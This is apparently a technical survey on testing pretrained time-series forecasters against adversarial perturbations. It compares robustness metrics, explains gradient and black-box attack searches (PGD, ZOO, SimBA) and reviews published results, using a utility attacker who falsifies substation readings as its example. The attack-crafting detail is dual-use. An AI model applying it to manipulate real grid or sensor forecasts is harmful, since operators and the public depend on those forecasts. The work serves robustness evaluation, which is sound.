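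Noise tests often use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variance of the series with that of the noise on a logarithmic scale. At 20 decibels the noise has a tenth of the series' standard deviation, and at −10 decibels it has about 3.2 times as much. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark built on synthetic series, tests ratios as low as −10 decibels. For the household, this would mean noise with a standard deviation of 32 kilowatt-hours on readings that average 50, far more than any working meter would produce.

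Different types of disturbance can differ in severity even at the same scale. *Baguan-TS* uses one number for both the standard deviation of independent noise and the amplitude of a sine wave. About a third of the noise values exceed that number in magnitude, but the sine wave never does.

For most purposes the standard deviation is the best choice, if the evaluator computes it from a long stretch of clean data. A single context may cover an unusually quiet week, and a perturbation would inflate the context's standard deviation. The report should also give the perturbation's size in physical units. If the utility's load has a standard deviation of 30 megawatts, its limit of 20 megawatts corresponds to $\epsilon \approx 0.67$, within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. But 24 hours out of 2,048 is $r \approx 0.012$, about a twentieth of the smallest share they tested, so their averages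 are weak evidence about this attacker.

### Turning two errors into one score

Let $E_0$ be a model's error on the clean context and $E_1$ its error on the perturbed one. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao and colleagues report the absolute degradation $\Delta$, the robustness ratio $R$ and the relative degradation, which is the ratio's excess over 1 as a percentage:

$$\Delta = E_1 - E_0, \qquad R = \frac{E_1}{E_0}, \qquad \mathrm{RD} = (R - 1) \times 100\%.$$

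Zhang and colleagues use the relative error deviation, or RED. For an untargeted attack it is

$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{E_1 - E_0}{E_0 + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When $\eta$ is negligible, RED equals $R - 1$. A ratio of 3, a relative degradation of 200% and a RED of 2 therefore describe the same result.

Dividing by the clean error makes datasets with different units comparable, but it penalises accurate models. Suppose a perturbation raises one model's error from 0.02 to 0.06 and another's from 0.40 to 0.80. The first model has a RED of 2 and the second a RED of 1, so the first looks twice as fragile. Yet its error rose by only 0.04, compared with 0.40 for the second, and its perturbed error is still far below the second model's clean error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED can overstate the effect of an attack when the clean error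 is very low. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in conventionally trained networks. The faults they introduced raised the mean squared error of N-BEATS by 21.1 and that of FEDformer by 23.2, but the robustness ratios were 54.6 and 22.6, because N-BEATS had less than half FEDformer's clean error.

The same distortion arises between datasets. On clean inputs, TimesFM had a normalised mean absolute error of 0.02 for US births and 0.91 for a set of measurements from web services. A RED of 1 would mean an error of 0.04 for the births, which most users would accept, and 1.82 for the web data, where the forecast was already poor.

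Scores from different studies may not be comparable even when the formula is the same, because the studies measure error differently. If a perturbation triples every forecast error, the ratio is 3 in mean absolute error and 9 in mean squared error. Zhao and colleagues compute their ratios from squared errors and call a ratio of 10 or more catastrophic, which corresponds to forecast errors growing by a factor of about 3.2. Zhang and colleagues mainly use absolute errors.

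Researchers also have to choose how to average robustness ratios across datasets. Zhao and colleagues give TimesFM a ratio of 555, the mean of its ratios on six datasets. Dividing its average error under faults by its average clean error would give about 315. The gap comes largely from one electricity dataset with a ratio of 2,090. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who compares ratios from two papers needs to know which method each paper used.

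For a targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues measure both errors against the trajectory that the attacker wants and reverse the sign, so that a higher score still means a more successful attack:

$$\mathrm{RED}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{E_0 - E_1}{E_0 + \eta}.$$

If the clean forecast is 50 and a targeted attack aims for 45 but produces 46, the distance to the target falls from 5 to 1, so RED is 0.8. A score of 1, the maximum, means the forecast has reached the target. In an untargeted attack, a RED of 0.8 means that error has risen by 80%, and the score has no upper limit, so the two kinds of score should never be averaged together.

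Targeted scores also depend on how far the target is from the clean forecast. When the attacker wants to change only the last quarter of the forecast, the clean forecast already matches the target everywhere else, so $E_0$ is small. Any unwanted movement in the other three quarters then lowers the score a lot. UniTS scored −6.16 in one such test, which means its forecast ended up about seven times as far from the target as it began. Such a low score shows that the attacker missed the target, but the forecast may still have moved a lot, which would also harm the utility.

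### Average risk and worst-case risk

One perturbed forecast gives one error. To judge a model, the evaluator has to combine the errors from many series and many disturbances. Let $T_\theta$ be a fault whose settings $\theta$ include its size, timing and length, and let $\ell$ be the error of a forecast $f(T_\theta(x))$ against the outcome $y$. Zhao and colleagues define the average risk and the worst-case risk as

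$$\mathrm{AVG} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \ell\bigl(f(T_\theta(x)), y\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{WC} = \sup_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \ell\bigl(f(T_\theta(x)), y\bigr).$$

The average risk depends on $\pi$, the probability given to each setting. If $\pi$ comes from a utility's maintenance records, the average estimates the error the utility should expect from faults of this type. Researchers usually give every setting on a grid the same weight. Zhang and colleagues, for example, weight their 16 budgets equally, although changing a quarter of the readings by a quarter of a standard deviation requires far less access and is far less noticeable than changing all of them by a full standard deviation.

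Worst-case risk finds the single setting that does most harm on average across all series. An adversarial attack is more demanding, since it looks for a separate worst case in each context:

$$\mathrm{ADV} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \ell\bigl(f(x + \delta), y\bigr).$$

Suppose fault A causes an error of 10 for one customer and 2 for another, while fault B causes 2 and 10. Each fault has an average error of 6, so the average risk and the worst-case risk across faults are both 6. An attacker who can pick the fault for each customer causes an error of 10 every time. In practice, the search for the most damaging fault may miss the true maximum, so the measured error under attack is a lower bound.

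Average and adversarial figures can differ widely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, found that adversarial changes harmed forecasters based on language models much more than random noise did. An operator would therefore learn little about the effect of faulty meters from the adversarial figure alone, and would underestimate the harm an intruder could do by relying on the average.

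### The choice of reference

Each of these scores compares the forecast with a reference, and the obvious choices are the model's own forecast from the unperturbed input and the actual outcome.

Comparing the perturbed forecast with the clean one measures stability. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) call a model robust at a given context if no disturbance below a chosen size can move the forecast distribution for any future step by more than a fixed Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two point forecasts of 50 and 60, it is 10. Checking this kind of robustness doesn't require the actual outcome, so an operator could do it before the forecast day arrives.

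RED breaks down when the reference is the clean forecast, because the clean forecast's own error $E_0$ is then zero and RED becomes $E_1/\eta$. With $E_1 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 10^{-8}$, RED would be ten million. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues print has this flaw for untargeted attacks, which it scores against the clean forecast. But their published scores range from −0.01 to 48.79, and RED cannot be negative when $E_0 = 0$. They must have scored against something else, presumably the actual outcome.

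Users care about the actual outcome, but scoring damage against it mixes fragility with inaccuracy. For example, suppose the same perturbation raises two models' forecasts by 10. On clean data, the accurate model is 2 too high half the time and 2 too low the other half, while the inaccurate model is off by 20 in the same pattern.

| Model | Clean MAE | Perturbed MAE | Clean MSE | Perturbed MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
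| Accurate (misses of ±2) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 104 |
| Inaccurate (misses of ±20) | 20 | 20 | 400 | 500 |

The inaccurate model appears perfectly robust under mean absolute error, because its misses grow to 30 half of the time and shrink to 10 the other half, leaving the average at 20. Mean squared error rises by 100, the square of the shift, for both models. It rises by that amount whenever the shift is unrelated to the direction of the clean misses, which is a good reason to report the absolute increase in squared error. The ratio of perturbed to clean squared error still favours the inaccurate model, at 1.25 against 26.

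An extreme case is a model that ignores its input and always predicts 50. Its ratio is 1 under every perturbation.

Reporting how far the forecast moved, alongside the change in error, solves most of this problem. Let $D$ be the mean absolute difference between the clean and the perturbed forecast. Then, for mean absolute error,

$$|E_1 - E_0| \le D.$$

The movement therefore limits the possible damage. If $D$ is small, the forecast is stable whatever the outcome. If $D$ is large but the error barely changed, as with the inaccurate model, the perturbation strongly affected the forecast, but the increases and decreases in error happened to cancel out in the average.

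Stability in a forecast is desirable only when the altered readings are false. Yoon and colleagues also test whether a forecast stays consistent after one new reading arrives, and they measure the size of that disturbance by the reading's distance from the model's prediction. By this measure, even a correct reading counts as a disturbance if it is far from what the model predicted.

If a test imitates a real change, such as a factory closing, the original future values are no longer the right target, and the evaluator has to change them too. The framework in Zhao and colleagues' paper on stress testing allows for this, whereas *TS-Fault* always keeps the original values. If future readings contain noise, no model can predict them exactly. *SynTSBench* generates its own series, so the true signal is known. It scores forecasts separately against the observed values and the true signal, and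 lists the optimal error for comparison. With real data the true signal is unknown, and part of the error on clean inputs may be unavoidable.

### What to report

The most useful record is a pair of errors for each context, one clean and one perturbed, scored against the same outcome. Readers can compute any of the scores above from these pairs. Pairing also keeps differences between easy and hard days out of the comparison. *TS-Fault* uses 20 pairs for each of its 120 combinations of dataset, fault type and severity. That is enough to detect typical damage, but a failure that affects one context in a hundred would appear in fewer than a fifth of samples of that size. A utility with years of history can run many more pairs, and should report the median and the worst few percent along with the mean.

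Plotting error against the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is better than reporting a single average. The evaluator plots the error in absolute terms, starting from the clean error at $\epsilon = 0$, and draws a separate curve for each $r$. Zhang and colleagues add such curves to their RED scores for this reason. An operator who can tolerate an error of 10 megawatts can read off the size of disturbance at which the model's error exceeds that limit.

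The model's errors can be compared with those of a simple forecast under the same perturbation. Suppose the utility loses a substation's 20 megawatts from its total for the last 24 hours, and its baseline copies those hours to predict tomorrow. The baseline forecast drops by 20 megawatts. If it missed by 8 on clean data, too high as often as too low, its mean absolute error rises from 8 to 20. Suppose the pretrained model missed by 4 in the same way and its forecast drops by 14, so that its error rises from 4 to 14. The baseline has the better ratio, 2.5 against 3.5, but the model has the lower error both before and after the fault, and its forecast dropped by less than the missing 20 megawatts. A model whose forecast dropped by 40 would be amplifying the fault. In an adversarial test the perturbation is tailored to the pretrained model, so the evaluator should also attack the baseline separately.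 If the baseline copies the last day, the evaluator doesn't need to search for an attack, since shifting those readings by $\epsilon$ shifts the forecast by $\epsilon$.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses two controls that also apply to forecasting. The first is random noise under the same limit as the optimised perturbation, which shows how much of the damage comes from the search and how much from the size of the change. The second is to run unchanged inputs twice. A forecaster that draws random samples, such as the original Chronos, can give two different forecasts for the same context, and a perturbation has a measurable effect only if it changes the forecast by more than the difference between those two.

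## Searching for the worst perturbation of a fixed model

Testing with random noise measures the harm done by arbitrary changes of a given size. Finding the most harmful change within a budget requires a search, and the fastest searches use the model's gradients. These can be computed even when the weights are frozen. During training, backpropagation computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the same algorithm can do this for each input reading instead. Anyone who has downloaded a model can therefore work out which of the 128 readings matter most to a particular forecast, and in which direction to push each one to increase the error.

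### What the search maximises

Zhang and colleagues write untargeted and targeted attacks as one problem:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} g(\delta), \qquad g(\delta) = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\phi(x + \delta),\, y\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation budget, $\mathcal{L}$ is a forecasting loss such as the mean squared error, and $y$ is a reference. An untargeted attack sets $\lambda = +1$ and uses the clean forecast as $y$, while a targeted attack sets $\lambda = -1$ and uses the trajectory the attacker wants.

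The table shows each type of target from the earlier formula, $y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$, for a clean forecast of 40, 50 and 60.

| Target | Setting | Example | Values that Zhang and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $a > 0$, $c = 0$ | $a = 0.5$ gives 20, 25, 30 | $a$ = 0.5 and 2 |
| Flipping | $a < 0$, $c = 0$ | $a = -1$ gives −40, −50, −60 | $a$ = −1 |
| Drift | $a = 1$, $c(\tau) = b\tau$ | $b = 2$ gives 42, 54, 66 | $b$ = 0.05 and 0.1 |
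| Local offset | $a = 1$, $c$ nonzero at chosen steps | +5 at the last step gives 40, 50, 65 | First or last quarter, first or last half |

An attacker who wants tomorrow's evening peak to look low can minimise the sum of the forecasts for those hours, without specifying a whole target trajectory. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes an earlier attack of this kind, which raises or lowers the forecast values and uses a trained classifier to choose the direction for each context.

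A gradient-based search on the untargeted objective fails if it starts at $\delta = 0$. The perturbed forecast equals the reference there, so the squared error and its gradient are both zero. The search never moves, and the model looks perfectly robust. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids the problem.

### Why random changes miss the worst case

Suppose a model forecasts the next value as the average of the last 100 readings, so that each reading has a weight of 0.01, and an attacker may change each reading by at most $\epsilon$. If every reading goes up by $\epsilon$, the forecast rises by $100 \times 0.01 \times \epsilon = \epsilon$, and no permitted change moves it further. If a coin toss decides whether each reading goes up or down, most of the changes cancel. The average movement is zero and its standard deviation is

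$$0.01\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{100} = 0.1\,\epsilon.$$

Changing every reading by $\epsilon$ typically moves a forecast much less when the signs are random than when they are chosen to do the most damage. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the readings with weights $w_i$, the worst signs move it by $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$, and random signs move it by about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. For equal weights, the ratio is the square root of the number of readings, which is about 11 for a context of 128 and 45 for one of 2,048. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why changes too small to see can mislead image classifiers, since the combined effect grows with the number of inputs even when the limit on each input stays the same.

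Running more noise tests helps little. In the example, the most damaging of 10,000 random sign patterns would typically move the forecast by about $0.4\,\epsilon$, and only about one pattern in 1.8 million moves it by half the maximum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

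A fixed list of faults includes the worst case only if the evaluator happens to guess it. The worst pattern in this example is a constant offset, which a test for badly calibrated meters would have found without any search, but only because of this model's particular weights. If the model instead subtracted the average of the first 50 readings from the average of the last 50, a constant offset would have no effect, and the worst pattern would be a step halfway through the context.

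### Following the gradient

For a linear model, the sign of each weight gives the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its derivative. The method assumes that the derivatives stay the same over the whole step, but in a forecaster they vary, because a large change to one reading inflates the context's standard deviation and alters the effect of every other reading.

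Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the derivatives after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Zhang and colleagues use the update

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\bigl(\delta^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla g(\delta^k)\bigr),$$

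where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings the result back within the budget. For a limit on the size of each change, projecting just means cutting off whatever exceeds $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and Zhang and colleagues' step of 0.05, a reading that starts unchanged and keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit after ten steps. The rest of their 300 steps allow it to turn back as other readings change. Each step costs one forward and one backward pass through the model. The projection can also enforce physical limits, for example that a substation reporting 18 megawatts cannot lower the total by more than 18.

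Limiting the number of altered readings makes the search harder, because the search must also find which ones to alter. Fixing the positions in advance, as Zhang and colleagues do, is simple, but other positions may do more harm in some contexts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* describes a method that perturbs every reading, then masks each in turn to measure its importance, and keeps only the most important changes.

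The starting point could also affect which perturbation the search finds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The resulting perturbations differed greatly but did almost equal damage. If forecasters behave the same way, a few restarts are enough to estimate the damage. Many different patterns of false readings would also be about equally harmful, so a filter that recognises one of them would offer little protection. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in practice.

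The gradient must account for the model's normalisation. Some implementations of reversible instance normalisation treat the mean and standard deviation as constants during backpropagation, which leaves out part of every reading's effect on the forecast. In a model with this normalisation, the derivatives of any one forecast value with respect to all the readings must sum to 1, because adding 1 to every reading raises each forecast value by exactly 1. If they don't, the code is omitting part of the gradient.

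Searching separately for each context can also give the attacker too much freedom. Successive forecasts share most of their readings, and *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* points out that independent searches usually assign different false values to the same hour. An attacker who rewrites each request can do that, but one who tampers with a sensor cannot, because the database stores only one value per hour. The paper's method sums each hour's derivatives over all the contexts that contain it, then chooses one change for that hour.

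### Searching with forecasts alone

An attacker without the weights can estimate the derivatives by changing a reading slightly and watching the forecast. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, whose title stands for zeroth order optimisation, raise and lower one input at a time:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta_i} \approx \frac{g(\delta + h e_i) - g(\delta - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only reading $i$ and $h$ is small (0.0001 in their experiments). The error of this estimate shrinks with $h^2$. Each reading costs two model calls, so a full gradient costs 256 calls for a context of 128 readings. Chen and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 268,203 inputs, for which one full gradient would have taken 536,406 calls. They therefore updated randomly chosen inputs in small batches, and found that the Adam optimiser, which adapts each input's step to its past derivatives,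 worked better than plain gradient steps.

Zhang and colleagues limit ZOO to 500 queries. Each estimate takes two queries, so ZOO can make 250 updates, each changing one reading by 0.05. Together these updates can move the readings by at most 12.5 units, whereas a limit of 0.5 on each of 128 readings allows a total of 64. ZOO was the weakest attack in their tests, but that result reflects the query limit more than the models' robustness.

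The simple black-box attack, or SimBA, does not estimate derivatives at all. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, draw a random direction $q$ from a set of perpendicular directions of unit length, try a step along it, and try the opposite step if the first does not help:

$$\delta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \delta + \alpha q & \text{if } g(\delta + \alpha q) > g(\delta), \\ \delta - \alpha q & \text{otherwise, if } g(\delta - \alpha q) > g(\delta), \\ \delta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

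Each direction requires at most two calls, and Guo and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 per update on image classifiers. They never reuse a direction, so no step cancels another, and after $T$ steps the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of at most $\sqrt{T}\alpha$.

The 100-reading average shows how much these methods differ in cost. Each also needs one call for the clean forecast.

| Search | Model calls | Forecast moves by |
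|---|---|---|
| One random sign pattern | 1 | about 0.1 ε |
| Best of 10,000 random sign patterns | 10,000 | about 0.4 ε |
| Finite differences, one full gradient | 200 | ε |
| SimBA, one reading at a time with steps of ε | 100 | ε |
| Exact gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | ε |

Real forecasting models need more search steps because their derivatives change during the search. But a realistic attacker often controls only a few readings, so a black-box search needs fewer model calls. In the utility example, the attacker can alter only the last 24 hours, so a full gradient takes 48 calls, compared with 4,096 for the entire 2,048-hour context.

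The choice of directions determines what the perturbation looks like. Zhang and colleagues try three sets with SimBA. In the point-wise set, each direction changes one reading, producing isolated errors. In the cosine set, each direction is a wave across the whole context, and the slowest "wave" is a constant offset. Guo and colleagues begin with the slowest eighth of the waves. For 128 hourly readings, that would be 16 directions with periods down to about 17 hours, enough to distort the daily cycle but not a 12-hour one. In the wavelet set, each direction covers a limited stretch of the context. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, raises the readings for a few hours and lowers them by the same amount for the next few. It damaged forecasts the most in Zhang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it can make a sustained change at a precise position near the end of the context.

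Using only low-frequency waves speeds up the search but can exclude the perturbation that works. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on images, it cut the median number of calls to the model for an untargeted attack from 944 to 582. In targeted attacks, it still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 calls, while the point-wise search succeeded on all images.

Cosine and wavelet steps also need a budget check. One cosine changes nearly every reading, and several together can exceed $\epsilon$ at the hours where they add up. The SimBA update that Zhang and colleagues print has no projection, so a reimplementation should build the directions from the readings the attacker can change and clip each trial perturbation to the budget before calling the model.

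### Models without usable gradients

Zhang and colleagues could not run PGD on Chronos or TabPFN-TS, which they attribute to the models' use of discrete values. The original Chronos (*Chronos*, 2024) divides each reading by the context's mean absolute value $s$ and rounds the result into one of $B$ bins. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the spacing between bins as $30s/(B-1)$. The released models have roughly 4,000 bins, so for a household that averages 50 kilowatt-hours the spacing is about 0.37 kilowatt-hours, and a much smaller change usually disappears in the rounding.

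The forecast can still change slightly, because raising a reading also raises $s$, and the model multiplies its output by $s$. A derivative computed through this path is therefore nonzero but misleading, because it captures the rescaling and misses how the network's output would change if a reading moved to another bin. Finite differences with $h = 0.0001$ fail for the same reason, and would also fail on any hosted service that rounds its forecasts. SimBA works better because its steps can be larger than a bin.

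Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a way to keep using gradients. The evaluator applies the rounding on the forward pass but computes the backward pass as if the rounding had returned its input unchanged. The resulting derivatives are slightly wrong but still useful, though the search often needs more steps. They warn against making the substitution on the forward pass too, which worked far less well or not at all in their tests. In Chronos, each bin has its own learned vector, so the evaluator would also have to interpolate between the vectors of neighbouring bins on the backward pass.

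An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a similar model with usable gradients and then apply it to the target. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses such a surrogate for its prediction-time attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a surrogate as close to the target as possible, or attacking several surrogates at once. Chronos-2 does not round its inputs, so it is a natural surrogate for attacks on the original Chronos. PGD should also work on Chronos-2 directly.

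It is less clear what blocks gradients in TabPFN-TS. The model outputs probabilities over bins, but these change smoothly with the input, as does any average computed from them, so the binned output alone does not block gradients. TabPFN models also accept numerical values without first turning them into tokens. The obstacle may be data preparation that runs outside the software that computes gradients, in which case an evaluator could rewrite that part.

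Even when a gradient exists, it can be useless for the search. In TimeMoE, where a gate chooses the experts for each token, the gradient describes how the output changes within the chosen experts but not the jump when a change to the input makes the gate choose others. Athalye and colleagues found that gradients often vanish or explode in systems that repeatedly feed their output back in as input, as models that forecast step by step do. In a targeted attack, the evaluator can avoid this by feeding in the target values during the search instead of the model's own forecasts, and then measuring the result on a normal forecast. If a model draws random samples, the gradient differs from run to run, so each step of the search should use a gradient averaged over many samples.

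### Recognising a failed attack

A search can produce a low score because the model is robust or because the search is weak. In gradient masking, a model resists attacks only because its gradients are uninformative. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Rounding and gating can also unintentionally mask the gradients of the pretrained forecasters.

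The most telling sign that a gradient attack understates a model's vulnerability is a black-box attack that does more damage. The gradient attack has strictly more information, so it should do at least as much damage. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applies this test to image classifiers using SPSA, a black-box method that estimates the gradient by changing all inputs at once in random directions. On TimeMoE, the black-box attack SimBA did more damage than the gradient attack PGD on all eight of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, so the model's low PGD scores are poor evidence of robustness. It would be an equally bad sign if random noise did more damage than PGD, or if a single large step did more than many small ones.

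A larger budget should never reduce the damage, because it still permits every perturbation the smaller one did. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted attacks sometimes ended farther from the target as the budget grew, and suggest that the attack oversteered. Oversteering is a failure of the search, which could have kept the better perturbation from the smaller budget. The same reasoning applies to UniTS's score of −6.16. Leaving the input unchanged is always allowed and scores 0, so a search that returned the best perturbation it had tried, including no change, could hardly have scored far below 0.

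Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of search steps. If the damage grows, the original search had not finished, and its result understates the model's weakness. If it doesn't grow, the search may still be stuck, so the evaluator should also vary the step size and the starting point. By their figures for image classifiers, gradient attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 calls to the model.

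Forecasting offers two checks that image classification lacks. First, the evaluator can run the attack code on the 100-reading average, where the right answer is known to be $\epsilon$. Second, adding $\epsilon$ to every reading in the context of a model with reversible instance normalisation moves every forecast value by $\epsilon$, so an untargeted search that may alter the whole context has failed if it moves every value by less than that. Zhang and colleagues list this normalisation for all four models they attacked with PGD.

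No single attack finds the worst perturbation for every input. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise taking the most damaging result from any attack on each input, then averaging across inputs.

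## What adversarial tests of frozen models have found

Zhang and colleagues have run the widest set of such searches on pretrained forecasters so far. They tested six models, which were TimesFM (200 million parameters), Moirai (91 million), Chronos (46 million), TabPFN-TS (11 million), TimeMoE and UniTS. They used eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, covering Seattle road traffic, web services, electricity consumption, transformer readings, retail sales, weather in Jena, solar power and US births. The scores below come from the study's first version, of May 2025. Each is an average over the 16 budgets described earlier, with a context of 128 readings.

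The table shows the relative error deviation (RED) under untargeted attacks. A RED of 1 means the error doubled. Chronos and TabPFN-TS have scores only for SimBA, the black-box search.

| Model | PGD, lowest to highest dataset | PGD, mean | SimBA, lowest to highest dataset | SimBA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 33.05 | 0.96 to 3.99 | 2.24 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 0.52 to 2.50 | 1.35 |
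| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.37 to 1.60 | 0.77 |
| Chronos | – | – | 0.05 to 1.11 | 0.43 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.92 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.23 | 0.07 |

Under PGD, TimesFM's error grew at least fifteenfold on every dataset and almost fiftyfold on solar power. On electricity, its normalised error rose from 0.27 to roughly 7.6, so the forecast missed by more than seven times the actual consumption. Any plausibility check would reject such a forecast. SimBA raised the electricity error only to about 0.66, which is easier to overlook.

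Zhang and colleagues observe that the models with the best clean accuracy were often the most vulnerable. Some of that pattern arises because RED divides by the clean error. Under SimBA on US births, TimesFM had a higher RED than TabPFN-TS (3.16 against 2.50), but its error after the attack was far lower (about 0.08 against 0.35). Moirai had a RED of 0.39 on both the births and the web-service data, but its normalised error rose by about 0.01 on the births data and 0.46 on the web-service data. Dividing by the clean error does not explain TimesFM's collapse under PGD, because its absolute errors are enormous too.

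The births dataset is also small, with one series and 36 test windows (20 daily, 14 weekly and 2 monthly), so its scores are less certain than those for electricity, which has 370 series.

Scoring the forecasts with CRPS instead of absolute error barely changes the ranking. Moirai, the only model in the PGD tests that outputs a distribution, had a slightly higher RED in CRPS than in absolute error on six of the eight datasets, so the attack seems to have damaged its uncertainty estimates a little more than its central forecast.

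### The low scores of TimeMoE and UniTS

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some designs, such as TimeMoE's gating, may offer "implicit robustness". But SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, which is a sign of gradient masking. On the Jena weather data, RED was 0.04 under PGD and 0.41 under SimBA. SimBA was also more damaging in the targeted tests. When the attacker tried to change the whole forecast, PGD scored between −0.13 and 0.23 on TimeMoE, and SimBA between 0.38 and 0.60. Under SimBA, TimeMoE was the third most vulnerable of the six models.

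UniTS had low scores under both attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on several tasks, but UniTS also differs from the other models in architecture and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. There are also two reasons to suspect that the searches missed its weak points.

In the targeted tests, PGD moved UniTS's forecast 45% of the way to its mirror image, averaged over datasets and budgets. The untargeted search could have used the same perturbations, since it had the same budgets. It should therefore have done more damage than it did, unless a few datasets account for most of the 45%.

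The searches on UniTS also seem to fail the constant-offset check described earlier, at least on US births. Suppose ε is in standard deviations, and the number of births has a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean. At the largest budget, a constant offset would then move the forecast by 0.10 of the mean. With a clean error of 0.02, the perturbed error would be at least 0.08, a RED of 3. Even if the other 15 budgets did no damage, the average RED would be about 0.19. The published scores are 0.06 for PGD and −0.01 for SimBA, so if the assumed standard deviation is about right, both searches did less damage than a constant offset, which requires no search.

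Chronos's robustness is harder to judge. SimBA damaged its forecasts about as much as Moirai's but could hardly steer them towards a target, perhaps because Chronos's rounding absorbs small changes. However, SimBA is the only type of search with detailed scores, and a gradient attack that works around the rounding might do better.

### Steering the forecast

Zhang and colleagues tested five targets that alter the whole forecast and four that offset only part of it. In these tests, a RED of 1 means full success, and a negative RED means the forecast moved away from the target.

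| Model | PGD, whole forecast | PGD, part of it | SimBA, whole forecast | SimBA, part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.58 to 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.63 | −0.10 to 0.19 |
| Moirai | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.29 | −0.36 to −0.16 |
| TimeMoE | −0.13 to 0.23 | −3.85 to −1.54 | 0.38 to 0.60 | −0.94 to −0.04 |
| UniTS | −0.76 to 0.45 | −6.16 to −2.51 | −0.40 to 0.14 | −5.07 to −2.04 |
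| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 0.37 to 0.69 | −1.07 to −0.15 |
| Chronos | – | – | −0.16 to 0.06 | −0.65 to −0.40 |

Under PGD, TimesFM's whole-forecast score was lowest for the flip target, at 0.58. A flat forecast of zero would score 0.5 on that target, so the attack had, on average, begun to invert the forecast. The drift targets were the easiest for the attack to reach, with scores of 0.78 and 0.80.

Hiding the weights protects TimesFM less against targeted attacks, which try to shift the forecast in a chosen direction, than against untargeted ones. In the untargeted tests, PGD, which needs the weights, did about fifteen times as much damage by mean RED as SimBA, which only queries the model. In the targeted tests on the whole forecast, SimBA scored 0.42 to 0.63, not far below PGD. An attacker who can only query the model may be unable to produce absurd forecasts but can still shift them in a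 chosen direction, which is more useful if the attacker wants to escape notice.

Targets that changed only part of the forecast were harder to reach on every model. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the models rely on smoothness, which makes it hard to change one stretch without disturbing the rest, and because they lack strong constraints on the forecast as a whole. The scoring also explains some of the gap. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the last 12 of 48 hours by 5, but raises them by 4 and the other 36 by 0.5. The average distance to the target falls from 1.25 to 0.625, which gives a RED of 0.5. If the target is instead to raise all 48 hours by 5, raising them all by 4 gives a RED of 0.8, even though the attacker got equally close in the last 12 hours. Consistent with this, TimesFM's scores under PGD rose from under 0.3 when the target changed a quarter of the forecast to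 over 0.4 when it changed half.

For an attack on the evening peak, the evaluator should therefore measure the change in those hours directly and report the movement elsewhere separately.

### Position, context length, model size and horizon

Zhang and colleagues looked for the most sensitive readings by computing the gradient of the attack objective at each position and counting how often each position ranked in the top 25. Readings close to the forecast ranked there most often. For Moirai, specific positions also recurred across datasets, possibly because of how it splits the context into patches.

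Reliance on recent readings is not a defect in itself, since for some series repeating the last value is a good forecast. The gradients also describe only very small changes around the clean input, while the budgets allow much larger ones. Still, the finding is a concern for the utility in the earlier example, because the attacker controls a substation's last 24 hours of readings, which are few but probably affect the forecast most.

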